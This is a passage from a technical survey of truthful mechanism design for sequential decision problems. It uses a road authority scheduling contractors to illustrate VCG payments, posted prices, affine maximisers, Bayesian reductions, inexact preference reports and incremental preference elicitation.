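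*When Analysis Fails* (Parkes, 2009) calls the method "output ironing" because it corrects decisions after the planner has made them. The name comes from Roger Myerson's 1981 ironing, which adjusts the bids before the auction chooses a winner. *Self-Correcting Sampling-Based Dynamic Multi-Unit Auctions* (Constantin and Parkes, 2009) applies output ironing to buyers who want several units. *Monotone Branch-and-Bound Search for Restricted Combinatorial Auctions* (Lai and Parkes) changes the search algorithm so that its results are monotone from the start.

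Ironing works only if earlier decisions do not affect who arrives later or what they want. Otherwise the mechanism cannot compute what would have happened after a different report. The condition is plausible for theatre tickets but not for roads. If the authority puts off a repair, a pothole may turn into a collapsed drain, and no one can tell afterwards whether an earlier repair would have prevented it.

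Critical values raise the same difficulty even if the planner is already monotone, since they depend on what would have happened after a lower bid. Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins (2010), in *Truthful Mechanisms with Implicit Payment Computation*, avoid it by randomising. Their mechanism replaces an agent's bid, with a small probability μ, with a lower one drawn at random, and runs the planner once. Each agent pays its bid for whatever it receives, but an agent whose bid was lowered gets back 1/μ times that amount. On average, the resulting payments make honest bidding best for each agent, and nobody has to work out what a different bid would have led to. However, the refunds can be large. If μ is 1%, a refund is a hundred times the charge.

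One application is a search engine that must learn which advertisements people click on. Deterministic mechanisms that are truthful in every case lose at least on the order of T^(2/3) over T rounds while learning, compared with T^(1/2) for ordinary learning algorithms. The randomised mechanism loses on the order of T^(1/2), up to logarithmic factors.

### Posted prices

A contractor whose costs differ by job and by month has many private numbers, so one report can be higher than another for some costs and lower for others. Monotonicity in a single value is then not enough to guarantee truthfulness. The authority can avoid the problem by posting a price for every option and letting each contractor choose when it arrives. The contractor's choice cannot change the prices, so the contractor takes the option it likes best.

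If the authority in the two-slot problem charges 3 thousand euros for the first slot and nothing for the second, A takes the second and B pays for the first, which gives the optimal welfare of 18. If it charges 9 thousand for the first slot, B takes no slot and welfare falls to 10. Any algorithm, including a neural network, can set the prices, as long as the authority posts them before the contractor says anything.

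*Makespan Minimization via Posted Prices* (2017) compares posted prices with the best algorithms that decide without knowing the future, and notes that the prices can never do better than those algorithms. Posted prices are also truthful only for agents who choose once, because a contractor that returns every year may refuse a reasonable price now so that the authority lowers it next time.

### Optimising something other than welfare

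VCG payments also work for a planner that maximises a distorted version of welfare. An affine maximiser gives each agent i a positive weight w_i and adds a boost b(s, a) to each action in each state. It carries out the policy that maximises

$$\sum_i w_i\, V^{\pi}(s_0; r_i) + V^{\pi}(s_0; b)$$

and charges agent i the loss it causes to the rest of this sum, divided by w_i. An agent's utility, multiplied by its weight, then equals the whole sum minus a term it cannot influence, so the VCG proof applies again. VCG itself is the case in which all weights are 1 and all boosts are 0.

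The planner must still find an exact optimum, but for a different objective. This helps if the new objective is easier to optimise. For example, a large enough negative boost on every combination of two closures would limit the planner to one closure at a time, leaving far fewer actions to compare.

Kevin Roberts proved in 1979 that if there are at least three possible outcomes and agents may value them in any way, only affine maximisers can have payments that make honesty a dominant strategy. If his theorem applied to every sequential problem, a truthful planner would always, not just typically, have to optimise something exactly.

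But agents in an MDP cannot assign values to policies arbitrarily. Suppose the authority closes either the northern or the southern carriageway in each of two weeks, and the first choice doesn't affect the second. A contractor's value for a timetable is the sum of its rewards in the two weeks. If north-north is worth 5 to it, north-south 3 and south-north 4, then south-south must be worth 2. In general, a reward function has one number for each action in each state, while the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. With ten states and three actions in each, 30 numbers determine the values of 59,049 policies.

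This allows other truthful rules, such as a weekly majority vote by an odd number of contractors on which carriageway to close. Since the weeks are independent, nobody gains by voting for the closure they like less. The vote needs no payments or planner. Because it ignores how much each contractor stands to gain or lose, no choice of weights and boosts can reproduce it when there are three or more contractors. It may also be very inefficient, because two contractors who care slightly can outvote one who cares a great deal.

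The vote stops being truthful if this week's closure affects next week's options, because a contractor may then vote for a closure it dislikes to get a better choice later. An MDP with a single state is the other extreme, where an agent can assign any value to each action and Roberts's theorem applies in full. The theorem does not determine whether other truthful rules exist for the many problems in between.

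Curry and colleagues use affine maximisers to pursue goals other than welfare. Their program searches for weights and boosts that do well on average over a known distribution of reward functions. For each candidate, it solves the MDP exactly as a linear program over the frequencies ν_π. Small changes in the weights can change the best policy abruptly, which leaves ordinary gradient methods with no useful gradient. To smooth the problem, they either add random perturbations to the weights and boosts or add a small term that makes the policy change gradually. They compare both methods with a plain search through 10,000 candidates.

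| Problem | Measure | Dynamic VCG | Best affine maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 similar bidders, 2 sales | revenue | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 5 similar bidders, 2 sales | revenue | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| 4 unequal bidders, 3 sales | revenue | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 2 similar workers, 5 tasks | time until all finish | 1.01 | 0.88 |
| 2 unequal workers, 5 tasks | time until all finish | 1.97 | 1.63 |

The extra revenue comes from boosts that sometimes withhold an item, much as a reserve price does. Withholding items lowers welfare, and it raises revenue most when there are few bidders for each item. The smoothed searches usually found better mechanisms than the plain search, and they took at most a few hours, while the plain search took up to 32.

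Errors in this search reduce revenue but do not affect truthfulness, because the search is over before anyone reports. After the reports arrive, the mechanism must solve the MDP exactly to guarantee truthfulness, so Curry and colleagues remove the smoothing at that point. They suggest deep reinforcement learning for larger problems, but using it for this final step would lose that guarantee. Their largest auctions had five bidders and three sales.

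### Making an arbitrary planner truthful on average

If reporting truthfully only has to be an agent's best choice on average over the other agents' types, the authority can keep almost any planner and change the reports before passing them to it. *Bayesian Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (Hartline and Lucier, 2009) showed how to do this when each type is one number drawn from a known distribution.

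Suppose a contractor's profit from a job is 4, 5 or 6 thousand euros, each equally likely. Averaged over the other contractors' types, the planner gives it a slot with probability 0.5 if it reports 4, 0.7 if it reports 5 and 0.3 if it reports 6. A contractor with a profit of 6 would report 5. To prevent this, the mechanism replaces any report of 5 or 6 with the result of a fair coin toss between the two. Either report now gets a slot with probability 0.5, and suitable payments make truthful reporting the contractor's best choice. The other contractors are unaffected on average, because the planner still receives 5 and 6 equally often. Welfare rises slightly, because some of the probability of getting a slot moves from contractors with a profit of 5 to those with a profit of 6.

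In practice, the mechanism has to estimate these probabilities by running the planner many times, and estimation errors could leave a small incentive to lie. Hartline and Lucier remove this incentive by occasionally using a different rule that clearly favours higher reports. The resulting mechanism is exactly Bayesian truthful and loses at most ε of the planner's welfare, for any ε the designer chooses.

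In 2011, Hartline, Kleinberg and Malekian, and separately Bei and Huang, extended the approach to types described by several numbers. The mechanism draws 99 fictitious contractors from the known distribution and adds the real one. It then draws 100 stand-in reports from the same distribution and estimates how much each contractor, real or fictitious, would gain if the planner received each stand-in. It assigns one stand-in to each contractor to maximize the total gain, charges VCG prices for the assignment, and passes the real contractor's stand-in to the planner.

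An honest contractor's report comes from the same distribution as the 99 fictitious ones, so its stand-in is equally likely to be any of the hundred, and the planner's input has the same distribution as it would without the substitution. The mechanism still has to solve an optimisation problem exactly, but that problem is now an assignment of 100 reports instead of an MDP. Errors in the estimated gains made these versions only approximately truthful. Dughmi and colleagues (2017), in *Bernoulli Factories and Black-Box Reductions in Mechanism Design*, obtained exact Bayesian truthfulness with a technique that uses simulated runs to make choices with exactly the right probabilities, without estimating those probabilities.

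The loss of ε is relative to the planner's own welfare, so a planner that achieves low welfare will still do so under this method. Chawla, Immorlica and Lucier (2012), in *On the Limits of Black-Box Reductions in Mechanism Design*, proved that no efficient method of this kind works for every planner under a stronger form of truthfulness, where honesty must be best whatever the others report, if welfare must also be preserved on every input. Even the Bayesian version is impossible when the goal is to finish all jobs as early as possible. *Bayesian Truthful Mechanisms for Job Scheduling from Bi-criterion Approximation Algorithms* (2014) gets around this last result by requiring an algorithm for a modified problem in which each assignment of a job also has a cost.

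Types made up of very many numbers also cause trouble, because the method works well only if some of the stand-ins resemble the real contractor, and the number of stand-ins this takes can grow exponentially with the length of a type. If a reward function has 30 entries that can each be high or low, there are about a billion types. Gergatsouli, Lucier and Tzamos (2019), in *The Complexity of Black-Box Mechanism Design with Priors*, showed that any such method, not only the known ones, may need exponentially many runs of the planner to preserve a reasonable share of the welfare the planner achieves, even for one buyer with independent values for many goods.

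These reductions cover sequential problems in which the agents report once, at the start. They allow any kind of outcome, including an entire policy, as long as the authority can simulate what the policy is worth to a given contractor. With thirty contractors, 100 stand-ins for each, and ten runs per stand-in to average over the others' types, the authority would need to run its planner 30,000 times. That is feasible if the planner takes a second per run, but not if it takes an hour.

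None of these mechanisms covers agents who report again as their types change. A stand-in can replace a single report because it has the right distribution, but next week's type depends on the contractor's real situation this week. If the stand-in has a working crane and the contractor's crane has just broken down, the planner will schedule work that the contractor cannot do. A reduction for this case would need stand-ins for whole report histories that remain compatible with what actually happens on the road.

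## What it means to state preferences exactly

Posted prices and majority votes only require an agent to choose between options. For VCG payments, the authority has to know how much every policy it might choose is worth to each agent in money. If there are a thousand possible timetables, each contractor has to supply a thousand amounts, directly or through a reward function, even though the authority will use only one timetable.

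The planner compares the values of all policies, including those it doesn't use, so an error in any of them can change its choice. These values also affect what other agents pay. If B misjudges how much it values the plan that would be best without A, A may pay the wrong amount, even if the mistake doesn't hurt B.

### Only differences count

An agent does not have to know the total value of any policy. Suppose a contractor's office costs 2 thousand euros a month under every timetable. The contractor can leave this cost out of its report. The omission raises the value of every policy by the same amount, so the planner still makes the same choice. The amount also cancels out of the other contractors' charges, because each charge is the difference between two values that both include it.

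A contractor therefore states its preferences exactly if, for every policy π that the planner might choose,

$$V^{\pi}(s_0; \hat r_i) = V^{\pi}(s_0; r_i) + c$$

where c is the same for all policies. When agents report repeatedly, this has to hold from every state that the system could reach.

The office rent cancels out only if the contractor pays it for the same length of time under every policy. If the contractor can give up the office after its last job, a timetable that finishes early saves rent, so the report has to include the rent.

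Agents must report how much they value each policy, not just rank the policies, because the planner adds up the values of different agents. In some problems, a single number conveys all of these values. A contractor that can use only one slot just has to state its profit from that slot. *Simplified Mechanisms with Applications to Sponsored Search and Package Auctions* describes search advertising auctions in which an advertiser bids one price for eight or more positions on a page. That price determines the advertiser's value for every position if everyone knows how many clicks each position brings and every click is worth the same to the advertiser.

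### A rounded report

Suppose there are two policies, X and Y. Agent 1 prefers X by 7 thousand euros, but the form only accepts multiples of 5 thousand. Agent 2 prefers Y and can report exactly by how much. The authority uses VCG payments, so if it chooses X, agent 1 pays the amount that agent 2 loses.

| Agent 2 prefers Y by | Agent 1 reports 5 | Agent 1 reports 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Y, net gain 0 | X at a price of 6, net gain 1 |
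| 8 | Y, net gain 0 | X at a price of 8, net loss 1 |

If agent 1 could report 7, it would get the better result in both rows without knowing anything about agent 2. With the rounded form, it should report 10 in the first row and 5 in the second. If these are the only two possibilities, it should report 10 when it thinks the first is more likely. It no longer has a dominant strategy, even though the planner is perfect and agent 1 knows its own preferences exactly.

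### How much an inexact report can cost

The possible loss has a simple limit. Let W_i(π) again be the welfare of policy π at agent i's true rewards and the others' reported ones, and let Ŵ(π) be the welfare according to the reports alone. If agent i's report is within δ of the truth for every policy, then Ŵ and W_i also differ by at most δ. The planner picks the policy π̂ that maximises Ŵ, while agent i would be best off with the policy π* that maximises W_i. It follows that

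$$W_i(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \hat W(\hat\pi) - \delta \;\ge\; \hat W(\pi^{*}) - \delta \;\ge\; W_i(\pi^{*}) - 2\delta$$

Agent i's utility is W_i minus a term it cannot influence, so an inexact report lowers its utility by at most 2δ compared with the best report it could have made. This bound assumes an exact planner. If the planner can fall short of the reported optimum by ε, the bound becomes 2δ + ε.

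In the rounding example, a report of 5 understates the gap between X and Y by 2. Since constants cancel, we can count this as an error of 1 in each policy's value, so δ is 1 and the limit is 2. Agent 1 loses almost 2 if agent 2 prefers Y by just over 5.

Rădulescu and colleagues require both optimal planning and exact preference reports because without both, the authority can end up maximising something other than true welfare. A poor planner fails to maximise the reported total, and even a perfect planner maximises the wrong total if the reports are inexact. Making one more accurate helps little if the other is still inaccurate. If contractors know their costs only to the nearest thousand euros, the authority gains almost nothing by reducing its planning error from 10 euros to 1.

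The authority can reduce the error ε by buying more computing time, but only the agents can reduce the error δ, and the authority may be unable to find out how large δ is.

The limit applies to one agent's loss, given what the others reported. The loss in total welfare can be much larger, because the agents' errors add up. If thirty contractors each make errors of up to 1,000 euros, none can gain more than 2,000 euros by changing its report, but the plan may be worth 60,000 euros less than the best one.

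Errors can also add up over time. If an agent's reward function is off by at most η in each period, its error in the value of a policy can reach

$$\delta = \frac{\eta}{1-\gamma}$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, an error of 0.01 per period gives δ = 1, so the agent may lose up to 2. This is the worst case, where the report is too high in every period under one policy and too low in every period under another. If errors with a typical size of 0.01 were independent across periods, their discounted sum would typically be only about 0.07. But a contractor that underestimates the cost of night work will make the same mistake every night, so its errors will not average out.

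### Preferences over several objectives

When a policy affects several objectives, an agent has to state how it weighs them against each other. If each objective has a fixed price, such as 15 euros for each hour a haulier is delayed, an ordinary reward function is enough. In *A practical guide to multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2022) expect such prices when the objectives are goods that people trade on an open market.

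Other preferences are non-linear. Suppose a haulier loses a contract worth 50,000 euros if the authority closes a road for more than 12 days in a winter, but loses nothing if the road is closed for 12 days or fewer. One timetable closes the road for 10 days every winter. Another closes it for 20 days in a harsh winter and not at all in a mild one. Harsh and mild winters are equally likely.

Whether these timetables are equally good depends on when we apply the utility function u. Write G for the vector of total discounted returns from one run of the policy. The utility of expected returns and the expected utility of returns are

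$$u\big(\mathbb{E}[G]\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[u(G)\big]$$

Both timetables close the road for 10 days on average, so they have the same utility of expected returns, with no loss to the haulier. But under the second timetable the haulier loses its contract half the time, so the expected utility of returns is 25 thousand euros lower. If u is linear, the two criteria always agree, because the average of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the averages.

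The right criterion depends on the agent's situation. Rădulescu and colleagues compare two commuters. One has a monthly travel budget and wants to be on time at least 75% of the time, so averages over the month matter. The other must never be late, so each trip matters. Hayes and colleagues make the same point about patients, who care about the outcome of their own treatment. An agent can therefore describe its utility function perfectly and still get the wrong plan if the authority applies the function at the wrong stage.

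Neither criterion fits into an ordinary reward function when u is non-linear. The haulier loses nothing on the first 12 days of closure and 50 thousand euros on the thirteenth, so the cost of closing the road today depends on how many days it has already been closed. Hayes and colleagues describe the general problem as a loss of additivity, because the utility of the total no longer equals the sum of the utilities of its parts.

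If the criterion is the expected utility of returns, the authority can add a running count of closed days to the state. The count needs only 14 values, from 0 to "13 or more", but separate counts for ten roads multiply the number of states by 14¹⁰, or about 290 billion. A count does not help if the criterion is the utility of expected returns, because the expected return also depends on what the policy would have done in winters that did not happen, and no record of the current winter shows that.

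The VCG proof does not require additive rewards, only a number for how much each agent values each policy. An authority with a library of timetables could simulate each one and apply every agent's utility function to the results. If it uses a planner that searches beyond the library, it may have to choose between describing preferences exactly and having a problem it can solve exactly.

### Risk aversion

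Non-linear preferences about money cause a deeper problem, because they affect how an agent values the payments. The VCG proof assumes that an agent cares only about a policy's average return. This assumption matters because returns are usually uncertain. If the outcome and the charge are both certain, risk aversion does no harm, because an agent that prefers more money to less will still choose the report that leaves it with the most.

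Suppose a contractor can get a safe job with a profit of 10 thousand euros or a risky one that earns either 0 or 24 thousand, with equal probability. It judges each job by the average square root of the money it will have afterwards. With this utility function, the contractor is indifferent between the jobs if it has 8 thousand euros left after paying the authority's charge. It prefers the safe job if it has less than that and the risky one if it has more.

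If the contractor starts with 12 thousand euros, it should take the risky job when it is charged 2 thousand for either job, and the safe one when it is charged 6 thousand. The charge depends on what the other contractors report, so the contractor cannot tell the authority in advance how much more one job is worth to it than the other. It therefore has no exact report to make, however well it knows its own preferences. Reporting average profits does not work either, because the planner would then favour the risky job even when the contractor cannot afford the risk.

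### Agents who have no exact number

Some agents do not know their own values. This is harmless if they are risk-neutral and can estimate probabilities. A contractor whose costs are equally likely to be 40 or 60 thousand euros should report 50 thousand, because both its payoff and the VCG formula depend only on the average.

Stating preferences exactly is harder when an agent cannot put a price on an outcome at all. Rădulescu and colleagues give the example of a seriously ill patient weighing the chance of a cure against side effects. The patient may be able to choose between two treatments but not to state an exact exchange rate between the chance of a cure and side effects for every hypothetical treatment. Hayes and colleagues mention a study with seventeen objectives for buying a single tank. If each objective had just three levels, a buyer with arbitrary preferences would have to value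 about 129 million combinations.

Engineers often set the weights by trial and error, running the planner and adjusting the weights until the behaviour is acceptable. Hayes and colleagues object that this examines only a few of the possible weightings, so the result may be far from the best one. The method is even worse for preparing a report for a VCG mechanism. To set the other agents' charges, the authority needs to value plans that nobody looked at, and weights that produce one acceptable plan may give those plans quite wrong values.

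Preferences can also change before the plan is complete. Hayes and colleagues point out that a submarine may take more than ten years to build, and a new government may have other priorities. A report that stated the old government's preferences exactly would then not match what the new one wants.

An agent's preferences may be incomplete, so that it neither prefers one of two policies nor is indifferent between them. Suppose a resident compares a plan that gives her quiet nights with one that keeps a shortcut open. She would give up the quiet nights for the shortcut only if paid at least 400 euros, and the shortcut for the quiet nights only if paid at least 300. If she were indifferent, one euro would be enough to make her switch either way. Any number from −300 to 400 euros is therefore a defensible report of how much more the quiet nights are worth to her.

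VCG payments still ensure that if she reports any number in this range, no other report would bring her a result she definitely prefers. But more than one report now counts as truthful, and her choice among them affects other people. A neighbour who values the shortcut at 500 euros more than the quiet nights gets it whichever of these numbers she reports, but pays nothing if she reports 0 and 400 euros if she reports 400. If the welfare-maximising plan depends on which number she picks, that plan is also undefined.

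### When finding out costs money

Other agents could work out their values but would have to pay to do so. Suppose a contractor's profit from a slot is equally likely to be 4 thousand or 16 thousand euros, and a survey costing 1 thousand would reveal which. If the contractor skips the survey, it should report the average, 10 thousand euros.

Whether the survey is worth buying depends on the price of the slot, which is the highest rival report. At a price of 2, the contractor wants the slot whatever the survey shows, and at 18 it never does, so the survey is a waste in both cases. At a price of 10, the contractor expects to gain nothing without the survey. With it, the contractor can take the slot only when its profit is 16, and so gains 3 on average, or 2 after paying for the survey. The survey is worth buying only if the price is between 6 and 14.

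The contractor still has a dominant strategy for reporting what it knows, but not for deciding how much to find out. In the early 2000s, Kate Larson and Tuomas Sandholm studied agents like this and called their behaviour strategic deliberation. They found that a bidder may spend effort working out a rival's value, because that tells it whether its own is worth investigating. VCG payments were supposed to make guessing about rivals unnecessary.

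Stating preferences exactly takes more effort as the number of policies grows. A contractor that carefully values a thousand timetables wastes most of that effort if only two had a chance of being chosen. An authority could avoid some of this waste by asking questions one at a time.

### Simpler reports with different payments

Bidders can still have an incentive to report truthfully when their reports are coarse. *Auctions with Severely Bounded Communication* (Blumrosen, Nisan and Segal, 2011) studies single-item auctions in which each bidder can send only a few different messages. In its simplest example, Alice and Bob each have a value between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The auctioneer asks only whether Alice's value is above 1/3 and whether Bob's is above 2/3.

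| Alice | Bob | Winner | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | Bob | 0 |
| no | yes | Bob | 0 |
| yes | no | Alice | 1/3 |
| yes | yes | Bob | 2/3 |

Answering honestly is a dominant strategy for both. If Alice's value is below 1/3, answering "yes" can only make her pay more for the item than it is worth to her, and if her value is higher, answering "no" can only make her miss a profitable purchase. Each price is the winner's critical value, as with monotone planners.

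The average welfare of this auction is 0.648, compared with 0.667 if both bidders could state their values exactly and 0.5 if the auctioneer chose the winner at random. With two yes-or-no answers, the auction achieves eight-ninths of the possible improvement. Its unequal thresholds help, since the best auction that treats the bidders alike reaches only 0.625. With k messages per bidder, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/k², so doubling the number of messages cuts it to about a quarter.

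The same method fixes the rounding example, so that agent 1 always does best by reporting its true interval. Suppose the authority asks agent 1 only which interval its preference for X falls into, and treats every preference between 5 and 10 as 7.5. If agent 2 prefers Y by 6, the authority chooses X, and agent 1 pays 5, the lowest preference with which it would still have won. If agent 2 prefers Y by 8, the authority chooses Y. Agent 1 could get X by claiming a preference between 10 and 15, but it would then pay 10 for something worth 7 to it.

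The rounded form caused trouble because the authority treated a rough figure as exact when it set the payment. This qualifies the survey's second condition, because dominant-strategy truthfulness can survive inexact reports, although the authority will sometimes choose the wrong policy. However, the general result of Blumrosen and colleagues covers only agents whose private information is a single number, so it excludes contractors whose costs differ by job and month.

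### Fewer outcomes instead of rougher numbers

When agents have many private numbers, the authority can keep the VCG payments and have agents value fewer outcomes. In *Simplicity-Expressiveness Tradeoffs in Mechanism Design*, Dütting, Fischer and Parkes (2011) analyse combinatorial auctions in which bidders may bid only on certain bundles. The auctioneer values every other bundle at the highest bid on any permitted bundle it contains. This makes the planner maximal-in-range, so bidding honestly on the permitted bundles is a dominant strategy.

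Suppose the road authority has twelve closure slots. There are 4,096 possible sets of slots, including the empty one. If the authority groups the slots into four fixed blocks of three, each contractor has to value only 16 combinations of blocks. But if twelve contractors each want a different slot, the authority can then serve at most four of them.

The loss also depends on how the authority forms the blocks, which it has to do before it knows which slots the contractors want. If only four contractors want a slot, the authority can serve all of them when their slots are in different blocks, but only two when three of those slots are in the same block.

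A restricted form is much less reliable if it leaves all the outcomes available but forces agents to misstate their values. Suppose a search engine assumes that the second advertising position is worth half as much as the first. One advertiser values the positions at 10 and 8, perhaps because many people click on the top position out of curiosity and never buy anything. A single bid of b commits this advertiser to reporting values of b and b/2.

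The advertiser would have to bid 4 to state the true difference between the positions, which is 2, and 16 to state the true value of the second position. The better bid depends on the other bids, because they determine whether the advertiser is competing for the top position or for any position at all. Dütting and colleagues prove that with VCG payments, at least three bidders and at least two positions, such an auction has an efficient ex post equilibrium only if the assumed click rates are exactly right.

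How much detail an exact report needs therefore depends on which plans the planner can choose. When contractors could report only costs that change linearly with time, the one with the cheap crane in May could not report its costs accurately. If the authority fixed the month of every job in advance and decided only which contractor does it, one cost per job would be an exact report. But the authority could no longer move a job to a cheaper month, so it would give up some welfare to make honest reports possible.

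### Does simplicity help when agents know each other?

The main case for rough reports comes from settings where bidders know each other's values. Milgrom (2010), in *Simplified mechanisms with an application to sponsored-search auctions*, calls a simplified mechanism tight if it creates no new equilibria. He shows that a simplified mechanism is tight if it satisfies outcome closure, which means that whenever the other agents use only permitted messages, each agent can do as well with some permitted message as with any message from the full mechanism. Perez-Richet, in *A Note on the Tight Simplification of Mechanisms*, proves that tightness and outcome closure are equivalent if agents can have any continuous utility function.

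The rounded form for agent 1 meets Milgrom's condition. Agent 1 reports 10 if it knows that agent 2 prefers Y by 6, and 5 if it knows that agent 2 prefers Y by 8. In both cases it does as well as it would with an exact report. Rounding makes agent 1 worse off only because it does not know agent 2's preferences.

A simpler form can even improve the outcome. If advertisers can submit a separate bid for every position, there is always an equilibrium in which the search engine earns nothing, for example one where each advertiser bids only for the position it expects to get. With a single bid for all positions, no such equilibrium exists if there are at least two bidders and two positions and every bidder values higher positions more. But Dütting and colleagues show that revenue can still be arbitrarily small compared with the revenue from honest VCG bids.

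They also find that bidders who know each other's values need to submit very few bids. In a VCG auction with n bidders, limiting each bidder to n bids leaves the set of Nash equilibria unchanged. With five bidders and thirty items, each bidder needs only five bids instead of more than a billion. If bidders don't know each other's values, a bidder may need to value every bundle to sustain an efficient equilibrium.

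This is weak support for simpler forms in the road authority's case. The authority uses a mechanism because contractors' costs are private, and contractors that knew each other's costs well enough to choose the right rough report could also use that knowledge to collude. Blumrosen and colleagues' result does not require agents to have such knowledge, but it assumes that they all send their messages at the same time. If they answer one after another, the answers that determine the outcome may not contain enough information to set payments that give agents a reason to be truthful.

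## Learning preferences through queries, comparisons and coverage sets

Preference articulation is the choice of how and when an authority finds out what agents want. The authority can do this before it plans, while it plans, or once it has a set of finished plans to show them. In the standard VCG mechanism, every agent submits a complete report before planning starts. Asking later saves agents effort, but their answers can then influence which questions come next and sometimes which goal the authority pursues.

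### What a full report costs

In an auction of m items, each bidder has 2^m − 1 bundles to value. Conen and Sandholm (2002), in *Partial-revelation VCG mechanism for combinatorial auctions*, give several reasons why bidders won't value and report them all. Valuing even one bundle may take a lot of computation, there are too many bundles, sending all the values takes a lot of communication, and bidders may not want competitors to learn their values. If the values follow a pattern, a compact way of writing bids reduces how much has to be sent, but the bidder still has to work out every value.

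Conen and Sandholm cite a proof by Noam Nisan and Ilya Segal that, in the worst case, bidders must communicate an exponential amount of information however they are queried, even if the auctioneer only wants an approximately optimal allocation. Segal (2006) describes a large class of problems in which any procedure that finds a suitable outcome must also reveal prices that support it. If items can interact in arbitrary ways, every bundle may need its own price.

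These costs arise even if everybody is honest. In *The communication cost of selfishness*, Fadel and Segal (2009) study how much more communication it takes to make honesty worthwhile. For an ex post equilibrium, the answers must contain enough information to calculate the payments as well as the outcome. For a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, they point out that the procedure may have to hide information from the agents. Otherwise a contractor could learn halfway through the procedure whether its rivals were weak that year, and lie only when they were.

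For some decision rules with only two agents, honest agents need to exchange c bits, but any procedure that makes honesty an ex post equilibrium needs a number of bits exponential in c. Making honesty a dominant strategy can require another exponential increase.

Choosing the plan with the highest welfare requires much less extra information, provided the authority can afford a deficit. Once honest answers have identified the best plan, the authority asks each contractor for just one more number, the value of that plan to it, and pays each one the sum of the others' answers. As in the taxi mechanism without charges, each contractor's own value plus its payment then equals the total welfare, so it wants the plan that maximises welfare. To recover the money, the authority also has to know what the others could have achieved without each contractor.

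### Asking only what matters

Conen and Sandholm propose an auction in which the auctioneer asks bidders about their favourite bundles first and stops as soon as the best allocation is found. Suppose two contractors compete for three closure slots. An extra slot can leave a contractor worse off, because crews on standby cost money. The authority asks each contractor for its favourite set of slots and the value of that set in thousands of euros.

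A wants slots 1 and 2, worth 12, and B wants slots 2 and 3, worth 11. Both want slot 2, so the authority asks for their second choices. A names slot 1 alone, worth 10, and B names slot 3 alone, worth 8.

| A gets | B gets | Total value | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 and 3 | 23 | no |
| 1 | 2 and 3 | 21 | yes |
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 20 | yes |

The authority can stop here, having asked for four values instead of fourteen. Any combination not in the table gives each contractor something it likes no better than what it gets in one of the last two rows, so it cannot be worth more than 21.

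It can also calculate the VCG payments. Without B, A would have got its favourite set, so B pays the difference between 12 and 10. A pays nothing because B already has its favourite. Conen and Sandholm prove that the answers suffice to calculate these payments for any number of bidders. This is because adding B's favourite set to the allocation that would be best without B, even if the two overlap, gives a combination worth at least as much as the chosen allocation. Apart from ties, the search has therefore already examined that combination.

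In the worst case, the agents still have to report every value. Counting answers also understates their effort, since naming a second choice among thousands of sets requires comparing many of them. The method saves the least when all agents must share one policy, because a combination is then possible only if everyone names the same timetable. If two contractors rank a thousand timetables in opposite order and their values are evenly spaced, the authority has to go through almost all of both lists.

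### Why the questions must settle the payments

Suppose the authority has one slot and asks A and B only for the range their profit from it would fall in. A's profit would be 100 thousand euros and B's would be 52 thousand. A answers "80 to 120" and B answers "50 to 70", so A gets the slot. The correct charge is B's exact profit, which the authority doesn't know, so it charges A 60 thousand, the middle of B's range.

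A could have done better by answering "60 to 80". This overlaps with B's range, so the authority would have asked B for an exact figure, heard 52 and charged A that amount, saving A 8 thousand euros. To remove A's incentive to answer this way, the authority must always ask B for the exact figure, even when it can no longer change who gets the slot.

In an iterative auction, the auctioneer queries bidders by quoting prices. If contractors A, B and C, with profits of 100, 60 and 20, compete for one slot, the auctioneer can raise the price until only one is left. B drops out at 60, and A pays 60, the VCG charge, without revealing how much more it would have paid.

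This is harder when agents want combinations. Suppose A values two slots together at 10 but has no use for one alone, B values the first slot at 8, and C values the second at 8. B and C should win, and each should pay 2. Without B, for example, A would win and gain 10, whereas with B, the other agents gain only C's 8. But A keeps asking for both slots until their prices total at least 10. If B and C pay those prices, B can claim that its slot is worth only 3 and leave C to pay the other 7.

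Conen and Sandholm note that iterative auctions depend on prices that equal the VCG payments, and that such prices may not exist. The auctioneer can give B and C a discount at the end, but to calculate it must keep asking about their values after the winners are clear. When each slot costs 5 and A gives up, the auctioneer knows only that C values its slot at 5 or more, but B's charge depends on the exact value.

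In *Auction design with costly preference elicitation*, Parkes suggests reducing the work for bidders with proxy agents, programs that bid on their behalf. A proxy stores the information the bidder has already given, uses it to bid, and asks for more only when necessary.

### Why honesty now depends on the others

When the authority asks questions one at a time, honesty is usually only an ex post equilibrium, because rivals can react to earlier answers. The same is true when agents report in every period.

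Suppose the authority asks A whether its profit exceeds 50, then asks B for its profit, and B can see A's answer. B announces that it will claim 95 if A says yes and 10 if A says no. A's profit is 100. If A tells the truth, it pays 95 and nets 5. If A says no and then claims 40 when the authority asks for a figure, it pays 10 and nets 90. So A should lie, even though the authority chooses the best plan for the reports and charges exact VCG payments.

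B's threat is strange, since B may end up paying 95 for a job worth far less, but it is enough to keep honesty from being a dominant strategy. Honesty is still an ex post equilibrium because, if B answers honestly, A has no reason to lie, even if A knows B's profit.

Hiding A's answer doesn't fully solve the problem if the next question to B depends on it, because B can infer something about the answer from the question. The authority could ask everyone the same questions regardless of the answers, but this would give up most of the savings.

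### Stopping before the answers are complete

An authority may want to stop even earlier, when it knows only that its plan is good enough. Hyafil and Boutilier, in *Regret-Based Incremental Partial Revelation Mechanisms*, use minimax regret to decide when. Let Θ be the set of all types consistent with the answers so far, and W(π; θ) the welfare of policy π if the true types are θ. The maximum regret of π is

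$$MR(\pi) = \max_{\theta \in \Theta}\; \max_{\pi'} \big[\,W(\pi';\theta) - W(\pi;\theta)\,\big]$$

The maximum regret of a policy π is the most welfare the authority could lose by choosing π. The authority picks the policy with the lowest maximum regret and keeps asking questions until that regret is at most δ.

The mechanism then charges each agent the highest VCG payment consistent with the others' answers. Let ε be the largest possible difference, for any agent, between the highest and lowest such payments. Crowley (2006), in a talk on *Regret-based Incremental Partial Revelation Mechanisms*, gives the guarantee that an agent can gain at most δ + ε by lying if the others are honest.

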